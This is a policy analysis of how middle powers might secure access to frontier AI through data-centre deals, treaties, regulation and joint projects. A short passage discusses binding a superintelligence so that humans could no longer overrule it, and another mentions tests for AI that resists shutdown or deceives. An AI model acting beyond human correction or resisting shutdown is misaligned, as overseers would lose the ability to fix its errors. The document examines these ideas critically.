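The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, gave similar advice in *The Race Worth Winning* (February 2026). The paper tells middle powers to adapt imported frontier AI to their governments and economies instead of "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives". It lists durable guarantees of access among the open questions.

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), also published through Carnegie, is not independent support for Leicht, because he co-wrote it. His co-author, Dean W. Ball, has advised the White House on AI.

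The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), a companion paper from the same month that Leicht also co-wrote, is addressed to Washington. It argues that the United States should become the world's default supplier of AI before China can offer a credible alternative. It recommends diplomacy, export financing and help for American companies to sell jointly, with a focus on treaty allies and important developing countries. It warns against selling chips to "sovereignty projects unlikely to succeed".

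The two papers advise middle powers to buy American AI and Americans to sell it. If both follow this advice, American companies gain customers and the US government gains allies who depend on American technology. The buyers gain too, if access stays reliable and affordable. Leicht is open about wanting a deal that suits both sides, and the advice isn't wrong just because it serves an exporter's interest. But a middle power's finance minister should get a second opinion on the options that earn American companies least, such as open-weight models and public computing.

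US policy has moved in the same direction. According to the Atlantic Council, the White House's Michael Kratsios presented new financing for American AI exports at the 2026 AI summit in India, along with a scheme to integrate partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology. The Atlantic Council does not list a guarantee of access to future models among the measures.

### A worked bargain

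Leicht described the terms of a possible deal to the non-profit 80,000 Hours on 19 June 2026. A country would offer about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, built within one to two years. In return, the developer would promise to sell in that country any model it sells in the United States. He would negotiate with companies rather than the US government because Washington can reopen a deal over an unrelated dispute, as it did with Britain over food standards. But he mentioned that OpenAI retreated from its British data-centre project, citing copyright and energy prices, so companies can change their minds too.

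*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) provides figures for testing such a deal, based on a model of a 100-megawatt site over twelve years. (Winter-Levy also co-wrote the Foundation's export paper.) In the United States, the site is worth about $10 billion to its owner, earns nearly $200 million a month once it reaches full capacity, and loses about $550 million in value for each year of delay. Multiplying by ten gives rough figures for a one-gigawatt site of $100 billion in value, $2 billion a month in revenue and $5.5 billion lost per year of delay.

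Few middle powers can build data centres fast enough to compete with the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that building one typically takes 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They estimate 22 months for the United Arab Emirates, before any delay from the war with Iran. Opening a gigawatt site 18 months later than an American one would cost the developer about $8 billion. Cheap electricity would not make up for this. In the model, doubling the American power price costs the owner less than a one-year delay, so even free power would save less than opening a year earlier. Faster permits and grid connections are therefore a better offer than subsidies.

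Suppose a country with Australia's output of $2.1 trillion can deliver the site in two years. The developer pays about $40 billion for the buildings and chips and promises access parity for twelve years. That amount is between the price of Stargate UAE and the roughly $50 billion per gigawatt that *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) budgets for a much larger project.

| Stage | What the developer loses by breaking the deal | What the country loses by breaking the deal |
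|---|---|---|
| At signing | $5.5 billion for each extra year that another site would take | The promised access and its planning costs |
| After construction | About $2 billion a month in revenue if the country cuts the power | The promised access, tax revenue and the trust of other investors |
| Once AI can replace the supply | Very little, since it can run its models elsewhere | Access at the time its economy most depends on it |

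At signing, either side can withdraw without losing much. If the developer has another site that would open just as soon, it loses almost nothing by withdrawing, and the country's only leverage is any penalty the contract sets.

The country's bargaining position is strongest just after construction, when it can threaten to leave the developer with what Leicht calls an "unpowered" data centre. Economists call this an obsolescing bargain, in which a foreign investor can demand good terms before it builds a mine or a power station but cannot take the investment home afterwards.

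The threat works only if the country can endure a standoff in which the developer withholds its models and the country withholds power. The country's loss depends on how much better the frontier models are than its best substitutes. If the difference is worth 0.5 percent of national output, the country loses about $0.9 billion a month, less than half what the developer loses in revenue. At 1.1 percent the losses are about equal. At 5 percent the country loses $8.8 billion a month and would want to settle first. The threat therefore weakens as AI becomes more valuable, even if the data centre still runs at full capacity.

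The developer's investment is also less permanent than a mine, because about 80 percent of its cost is computing equipment that owners replace every three to six years. A developer that installed its next chips elsewhere would abandon only about $8 billion of buildings and electrical equipment. A twelve-year promise may therefore be effective for only the first three to six years. A country could ask the developer to commit to replacing the chips at the same site, and to pay a large sum if it does not.

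Meanwhile, the site's share of the world's compute shrinks. A gigawatt site with the same chips as Colossus 2 would have compute equal to about 6 percent of that of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but only about 1 percent of the total Dean forecasts for the end of 2027. Newer chips would raise the second figure, but the country would have to keep adding sites to remain equally important.

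In the last stage, AI itself makes the country's contribution easy to replace. Advanced systems might speed up construction elsewhere or get the same work out of far fewer chips. Factories and chipmaking machines could also become easy to replace, and then the ally's 30 units in the earlier example would no longer be a reason to share. Leicht accepts that no bottleneck lasts for ever and hopes that a country will use the income from one to find the next. This may work if the change takes decades, but is much harder if it takes two years.

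### Promises that a government forbids

A company cannot lawfully keep a promise that its government forbids. The June order overrode Anthropic's contracts, and the company would have had to obey even if it had a data centre in Australia or Britain. With one there, it might have argued harder for an exemption. Leicht expects developers with large sites abroad to lobby for their host countries, with help from Nvidia. The June episode gives this some support, since Anthropic's own talks probably did more than allied appeals to end the order.

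In the interview, a week after the order, Leicht called Fable a "red herring" because no market had the model, so nobody had broken access parity. He was right about the outcome, but the order covered only foreign nationals, so a developer that could reliably check nationality might have kept serving Americans alone. American institutions did get Mythos 5 back first.

Leicht says that data centres matter less for gaining access to such restricted models. For that, a country would mainly have to meet American security standards, including limits on its companies' ties to China. In *The Moonshot*, written within days of the order, he was more pessimistic, concluding that no economic incentive "truly binds this sort of administration". On that view, trading compute for access protects a country against a developer's commercial decisions and perhaps mild political pressure, but not against a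 determined White House.

The contract could still include a remedy if Washington intervenes, for example the right for the host to use a tenth of the site's compute at cost and run open-weight models on it. At a site like Colossus 2, that would be equivalent to about 116,000 H100s, more than three times what Mistral financed in March. The developer could honour this clause without supplying the forbidden model. However, the US government might object to handing over the chips, and some governments would refuse to use the best open models for sensitive work because they are Chinese.

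### Forethought's two stages

Davidson expects the United States to dominate the world economy if it develops superintelligence, so his plan for Forethought also covers the period when allies have little left to trade. In the first stage, while America needs their help against China, allies supply it with chips, support it diplomatically and militarily, and build up industries that AI makes more valuable, such as robots and batteries. In return they ask for the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable models for their armed forces.

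Davidson also suggests that countries use American models widely, so that developers would lose more by cutting them off, and invest in the developers in return for guarantees of access. But heavy use also increases a country's own losses from a cut-off, and ordinary shares do not come with a right to use a model.

The plan also relies on a threat, which Leicht avoids, that allies would send their chips and chipmaking machines to China and use Chinese AI if Washington refused them access. Chinese models are good enough to be a real alternative for many uses. But ASML cannot easily build its machines without American technology, and Taiwan would be arming the state most likely to invade it. Davidson concedes that the idea is far outside what politicians would now consider. A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would ruin the country making it, though a group of suppliers might credibly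 threaten a partial or temporary stoppage.

To stop the United States from breaking its promise later, Davidson suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if they lost access. The United States would have to agree to these while it still needed allied chips, and would be accepting a permanent foreign threat to some of its most valuable property. A false alarm or a hacked switch could also start a war.

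In the second stage, allies who see the United States heading for total dominance would first ask for a pause. They would also ask Washington to build its superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson thinks the United States might accept because it could still become very rich and secure while giving up only the option of conquest. In return, other countries would cooperate economically and not threaten its data centres.

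### What binding an AI system would involve

A promise of this kind has to hold even after American leaders change their minds. Each part of it would need a different check:

| What must be true | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| The AI refuses to help attack or coerce other countries | Outside testers, if they had the model and enough time |
| The government has no other powerful AI without this restriction | Inspectors with access to secret military and company sites |
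| The government cannot remove the restriction | Nobody, with present methods |

Britain's AI Security Institute has the skills to attempt the first check, but depends on developers to give it models. No foreign body has the access needed for the second. The last check is the hardest because the government could retrain the system, build a stronger one, change the law or bomb the data centres it runs on. The checker would have to judge whether all of these would fail, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

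The wording would cause trouble too, because an invasion clearly violates a country's sovereignty, but a tariff, a sanction or a refusal to sell a model may not. Someone would have to decide such cases, and if the AI decided them, both the United States and its allies would be subject to its judgement. The restriction would be permanent only if Americans could no longer overrule the system, and then nobody could correct a mistake its developers had made in its goals. Davidson recognises that Americans might consider this insane, and expects any real version to hand over control gradually.

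Davidson has also suggested a commitment lasting only two years. This could protect other countries while AI improved mainly through better software. Later progress might depend more on new chips, which would make allied suppliers important again. A time limit reduces the danger of a permanent mistake, but inspectors would still have to show that the United States could not escape the restriction in that time.

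Allies have the most bargaining power now, while Washington has little reason to restrict a system it does not yet have. Davidson therefore wants them to start with the smaller demands that the US government disclose the rules governing the AI it uses and that military AI obey international law. A host country's data-centre contract could include a right to test each new model. Testing would show how the commercial model behaves, but the developer could not extend the right to classified military systems without the US government's consent.

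## Proposals for joint treaties, common rules and shared AI development

A host country that wins the right to test new models still has no say over whether anyone builds superintelligence. Two treaty drafts from 2025 would stop every country from building it, one starting with the middle powers and the other with the United States and China. Governments have been more cautious, and most of what they have agreed or proposed in 2026 has no legal force.

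### Two treaty designs

Amadori and colleagues consider the Vassal's Wager a bad bet. Their *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty coalition that could form without either leading power. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of world output and 20 percent of world population. A government could therefore sign early without confronting the United States or China almost alone.

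The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give control to an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. The council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but a small council could change the rules faster.

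| Clause | Middle-power coalition | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Start | States with 20% of world output and 20% of world population | The United States and China |
| Control | Red lines and penalties agreed in advance | Executive Council |
| Limits on training | Left to a separate verification agreement | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> operations; approval and monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Chips | No exports of AI hardware to non-members | Authorities locate existing chips, track new ones and inspect their use |
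| AI services | Members restrict imports from non-members | Current AI applications stay available |
| States that refuse | Sanctions, embargoes, isolation and, in extreme cases, force | Sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of their projects |

The designs are partly compatible. Amadori and colleagues focus on how to pressure non-members, and suggest MIRI's articles as one possible verification agreement.

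MIRI's training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is very low. Mistral's 13,800 chips could reach it in about 20 hours, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times that much computation. The draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, but they are enough to run a large open model, so a ministry could keep using one without inspectors on site.

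The draft also restricts some AI research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same computation. Inspectors would enforce these restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Middle powers would have to accept these intrusions under rules that two other governments control. Scher and colleagues expect most to join anyway, for security, for access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or to avoid sanctions.

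### Pressure and retaliation

The middle-power coalition would increase its pressure as a non-member's research became more dangerous:

1. Members restrict trade with non-members in AI hardware, software and services.
2. They tighten export controls and add targeted sanctions.
3. They impose broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases they treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim a right of self-defence.

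Amadori and colleagues objected to nuclear threats because nobody could say which training run would trigger them. Fixing each penalty in advance partly answers that objection. The last step is still hard to believe. The United Nations Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few middle powers would strike a nuclear-armed state's data centres because that state had breached a treaty it never signed.

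Members would impose penalties together, so that any retaliation fell on all of them. This works best against tariffs, whose costs a group can share, and less well against the loss of military protection, since no group of middle powers could replace the United States in defending South Korea. Washington could also punish one member and offer another an exemption. It negotiated separately with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan in its recent tariff talks.

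The first stage would also harm the members. By restricting AI services from non-members, they would cut off their own access to AI models, as the June order did for less than three weeks, but this time to many more models. An Australian bank would lose its best defensive tools while attackers elsewhere kept theirs.

The entry thresholds make India very important. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia have about 30 percent of world output but only 9 percent of world population. Without India, they would need Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil to reach the 20 percent population threshold. The EU and India could meet both thresholds alone. That coalition would include ASML but not Taiwan's chip factories or South Korea's memory plants, so its export controls would be much weaker than its economic weight suggests. A threshold based on shares of the chip supply chain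 would better measure the coalition's power over AI.

### Which treaty could start, and which could hold

Middle powers could begin the first treaty at any time. MIRI's treaty needs only the United States and China, but they have the most to give up, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, the United States is the larger obstacle.

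Chatham House (2026) calls global coordination on AI "close to impossible" at present and advises governments to prepare for what they could agree after a crisis. A disaster could change the situation quickly. If it frightened the two leading powers, they could sign an agreement faster than dozens of middle powers could ratify one.

Nuclear treaties give some idea of which design would last. No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which non-nuclear states brought into force in 2021. But that treaty has no trade penalties, so it is weaker than the coalition Amadori and colleagues propose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had American and Soviet backing, and nearly every state joined even though it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. MIRI's design is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not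 have to give up the weapons they already had.

Whether the leading powers would keep to a pause depends on what they gain by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the game-theory paper, models two states that each either pause or race. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI, which hurts both states. The paper finds four possible situations:

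- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, because racing is too dangerous whatever the other does.
- **Trust:** each will pause if it expects the other to, and race if it does not.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the state behind it races to catch up.
- **Preemption:** both race.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states. A safe win has a value of 1, so a cost of 2 means losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

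| Assumptions | Cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable | Cost at which each state pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about who will win | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner gains 70% as much over the loser, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A leader who believed in a 15 percent risk of extinction would presumably put the cost far above 1.6. It is harder to convince leaders that the risk is real and that the other side will pause too. MIRI proposes inspections to address the second problem, but the model does not include them.

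Middle powers could change these numbers by imposing sanctions on any state that raced. If the penalty were worth a tenth of the value of winning, the cost needed for a stable pause in the first row would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, but the cost at which a state would pause alone would fall only from 8.9 to 5.2. Sanctions are therefore better at maintaining a pause that the leading powers have accepted than at ending a race. That favours starting with MIRI's two signatories and using a middle-power coalition to help enforce the agreement. But a tenth of the value of winning could be an enormous sum if the winner expected to dominate the world economy.

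The result is less reliable with more states. The paper predicts that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain, which is a reason for middle powers to think carefully before building their own frontier developer.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

A treaty is easier to write when its members already have similar laws. Schwab and colleagues searched 101 laws, strategies and guidelines from their twenty middle-power jurisdictions for provisions on the assessment of large-scale risks, the evaluation of models, prohibitions and how authorities monitor them, and the reporting of serious incidents. They found 382 such provisions.

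Of the 85 binding provisions, the European Union has 26 and Brazil 18. Ten jurisdictions have none of their own in force. Japan has provisions in all four areas but no binding law in any of them, although an expert told the researchers that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

The gap between how much jurisdictions do and how much they can enforce is clearest in AI evaluation. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding, and 90 let organisations assess themselves. Two of the six bind developers. One is the EU's and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI law, though the study's summary omits Article 30. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

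The 127 prohibitions would be of little use to treaty negotiators. Ninety concern how people use AI, such as for manipulation or surveillance, and only 24 concern what a system can do. One prohibits helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capabilities. None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, while South Korea's computing threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> and comes with two further conditions. MIRI would ban training at 10<sup>24</sup>.

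Australia has 45 provisions, the most outside the EU, but its binding ones cover only particular sectors. New South Wales makes its agencies check whether an AI system resists being shut down or deceives people. Few other jurisdictions test for these behaviours, but the duty falls on the agency that uses the system, not the company that built it. The study's data end on 30 July 2026, before the Medicare breach became public. If Parliament passes the law that Albanese promised in November, Australia will be among the few countries with binding duties on frontier developers.

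### Whether the rules reach developers abroad

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. This gives the EU legal authority over American developers that few other governments have. Researchers disagree about whether its rules change the models people use elsewhere.

Schwab and colleagues summarise the arguments over whether the EU's AI rules will spread to other markets as its data-protection law did. That law spread because companies rebuilt their systems to comply and had no reason to keep a weaker version for use elsewhere. An AI company, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and, at little cost, give the extra documents only to its European customers. But most safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and training a separate model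 for each market would be very expensive. Tests and safeguards are therefore more likely to spread than reports and disclosures. However, the Code binds only the companies that sign it.

A developer can also delay a European launch or keep its best model for internal use, where rules tied to sales are least effective.

Governments with smaller markets than the EU's can set conditions as customers. Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires checks before an agency starts using a system and again after a major update. A group of middle powers could adopt the same purchasing tests, and a developer would have to pass them to win a contract with any member. The group could do this without a treaty or US agreement, but the tests would affect only the models that developers offered to sell to its members.

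### Building a model together

Other proposals call for several middle powers to train their own model together. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations estimated that a European "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. That is roughly what Colossus 2 has cost so far, and more than 20 times the laboratory's annual budget.

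Reaching the frontier would cost much more. Merchant cites an estimate of $500 billion, which would be $100 billion a year over five years. That is less than 0.3 percent of the combined annual output of the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which is about $37 trillion. Australia's share, in proportion to its economy, would be about $5.7 billion a year. Over five years, that is nearly nine times the budget of the most detailed proposal for Australian AI factories.

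At Colossus 2's price, $100 billion would buy the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, roughly what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had at the end of 2025. So a large enough coalition could afford to compete, at least for a while.

Time is a bigger problem for a joint project than money. A British data centre takes 34 months to build, and at the current rate the compute at the largest single site would grow about 29-fold in that time. The project would also need Nvidia's chips, which the US government could refuse to license for a competitor. American developers already use their best models to speed up their research, while the joint project would have to start with whatever models it could buy or download. It could probably build something better than Mistral's or Cohere's current models, but it could catch up with the leaders only if they slowed down or its members gave it wartime priority.

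Earlier joint projects offer different ways to run one:

| Example | Who pays and who decides | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | States pay according to national income and have one vote each | Decisions may be slow, and its tradition of open publication conflicts with keeping weights secret |
| Airbus in its early decades | National companies held shares and divided the work | Governments compete for jobs and data centres |
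| Intelsat, the early satellite network | Votes depended on investment; the United States began with about 61% | The largest contributor can overrule the others |

The members of an AI project would also have to decide who holds the weights, whether a member that leaves can keep a copy, and who can stop training if tests go badly. A member without a copy could lose access in a dispute, just as it could with an American supplier, but keeping copies in a dozen capitals would make the weights much easier to steal.

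Scher and colleagues reject joint development of superintelligence for a different reason. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that international management would not change this. Their training limit would also prohibit the project. A coalition could still build a model to gain leverage in talks about a pause, but it would then have to give up a model that had just cost it hundreds of billions of dollars.

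### Carney's coalition

Mark Carney has done the most to turn the idea of a middle-power group into diplomacy. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries should work together in "variable geometry", meaning different groups for different problems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes how Canada applies this to AI by building its own capacity, passing laws against specific harms and joining coalitions on particular issues. Canada's spending on its own capacity shows why it wants partners. The government has committed C$2 billion to computing, while Meta is investing C$13 billion in a single data centre in Alberta.

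In June Carney urged middle powers to build a "third path with impact". According to ANI's *Canada PM Carney Calls for Middle Powers to Build Third Path* (2026), he said Canada and the EU together had more people than the United States or China, and an economy of comparable size. Their combined population of about 490 million is larger than America's but about a third of China's. They produce roughly a fifth of world output, close to Amadori and colleagues' economic threshold, but have 6 percent of the world's people.

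On 30 October Canada and the EU launched an Alliance for the Future in Montréal. In their joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) promise "a common prosperity and economic security space", more resilient supply chains and closer coordination in the G7 and G20. These promises are political, and neither side can enforce them in court. BNN Bloomberg's *Carney pursuing ‘associate’ EU membership* (2026) reports that they are still negotiating associate status for Canada, which could create firmer obligations.

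*Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) reports that some Canadian foreign-policy experts wanted the summit to produce a Middle Power Charter. Their model was the Atlantic Charter of 1941, in which Roosevelt and Churchill set out principles for the post-war world. Like the proposed charter, it was not a treaty, but it influenced the institutions that followed. It also had the backing of the world's largest economy, which a charter between Canada and the EU would lack.

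The alliance so far has one country and one bloc as members. Brookings argues that middle powers can preserve a real choice of technology only by acting together. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would add the most to such a group because they could supply it with chips and memory. All three also rely heavily on American military protection, and Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan, already belong to Pax Silica.

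### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants an agreement that includes the leading powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the prime minister was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November Burnham named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

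- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These aims would let companies keep developing more powerful AI as long as humans stayed in control. That makes the compact easier to sign than either treaty, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee this control. Britain's own AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

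No other government has publicly joined the compact. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Australia and the EU, but not Taiwan. It decides by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could weaken or block the text, and its declarations are not legally binding. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed Britain's Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. Two summits later, in Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

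Britain has put this international effort ahead of a dedicated domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard would spare companies conflicting rules. But Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws before they reach an international agreement. Britain could start by requiring developers to submit their models to its institute, which would show other governments what the compact's third aim means in practice.

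For now, Britain is offering help. In April, technology secretary Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Burnham has since opened the institute's expertise to other governments. Countries such as Kenya could benefit before any compact exists, although the institute can share only what developers let it test and disclose.

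### The White House Accord

The US government has its own arrangement with American companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The accord does not restrict the development of superintelligence in the usual sense.

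Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

| Initiative | Who has joined | What binds them |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-power treaty | Nobody | Nothing yet; members would have to impose penalties |
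| MIRI draft | Nobody | Nothing yet; the Executive Council would enforce limits |
| Alliance for the Future | Canada and the EU | A political statement |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody besides Britain, its sponsor | Nothing yet |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Voluntary commitments with deadlines |

The accord is the least ambitious of the five, but it includes the companies that train the best American models, and its first deadlines are weeks away. Its outside audits resemble the independent checks that Burnham wants. However, the companies made their promises to Washington, so the accord gives a regulator in London or Canberra no right to choose the auditors or read their reports. Australia's proposed law would let its regulator require independent evaluation, though only for companies that operate in Australia.
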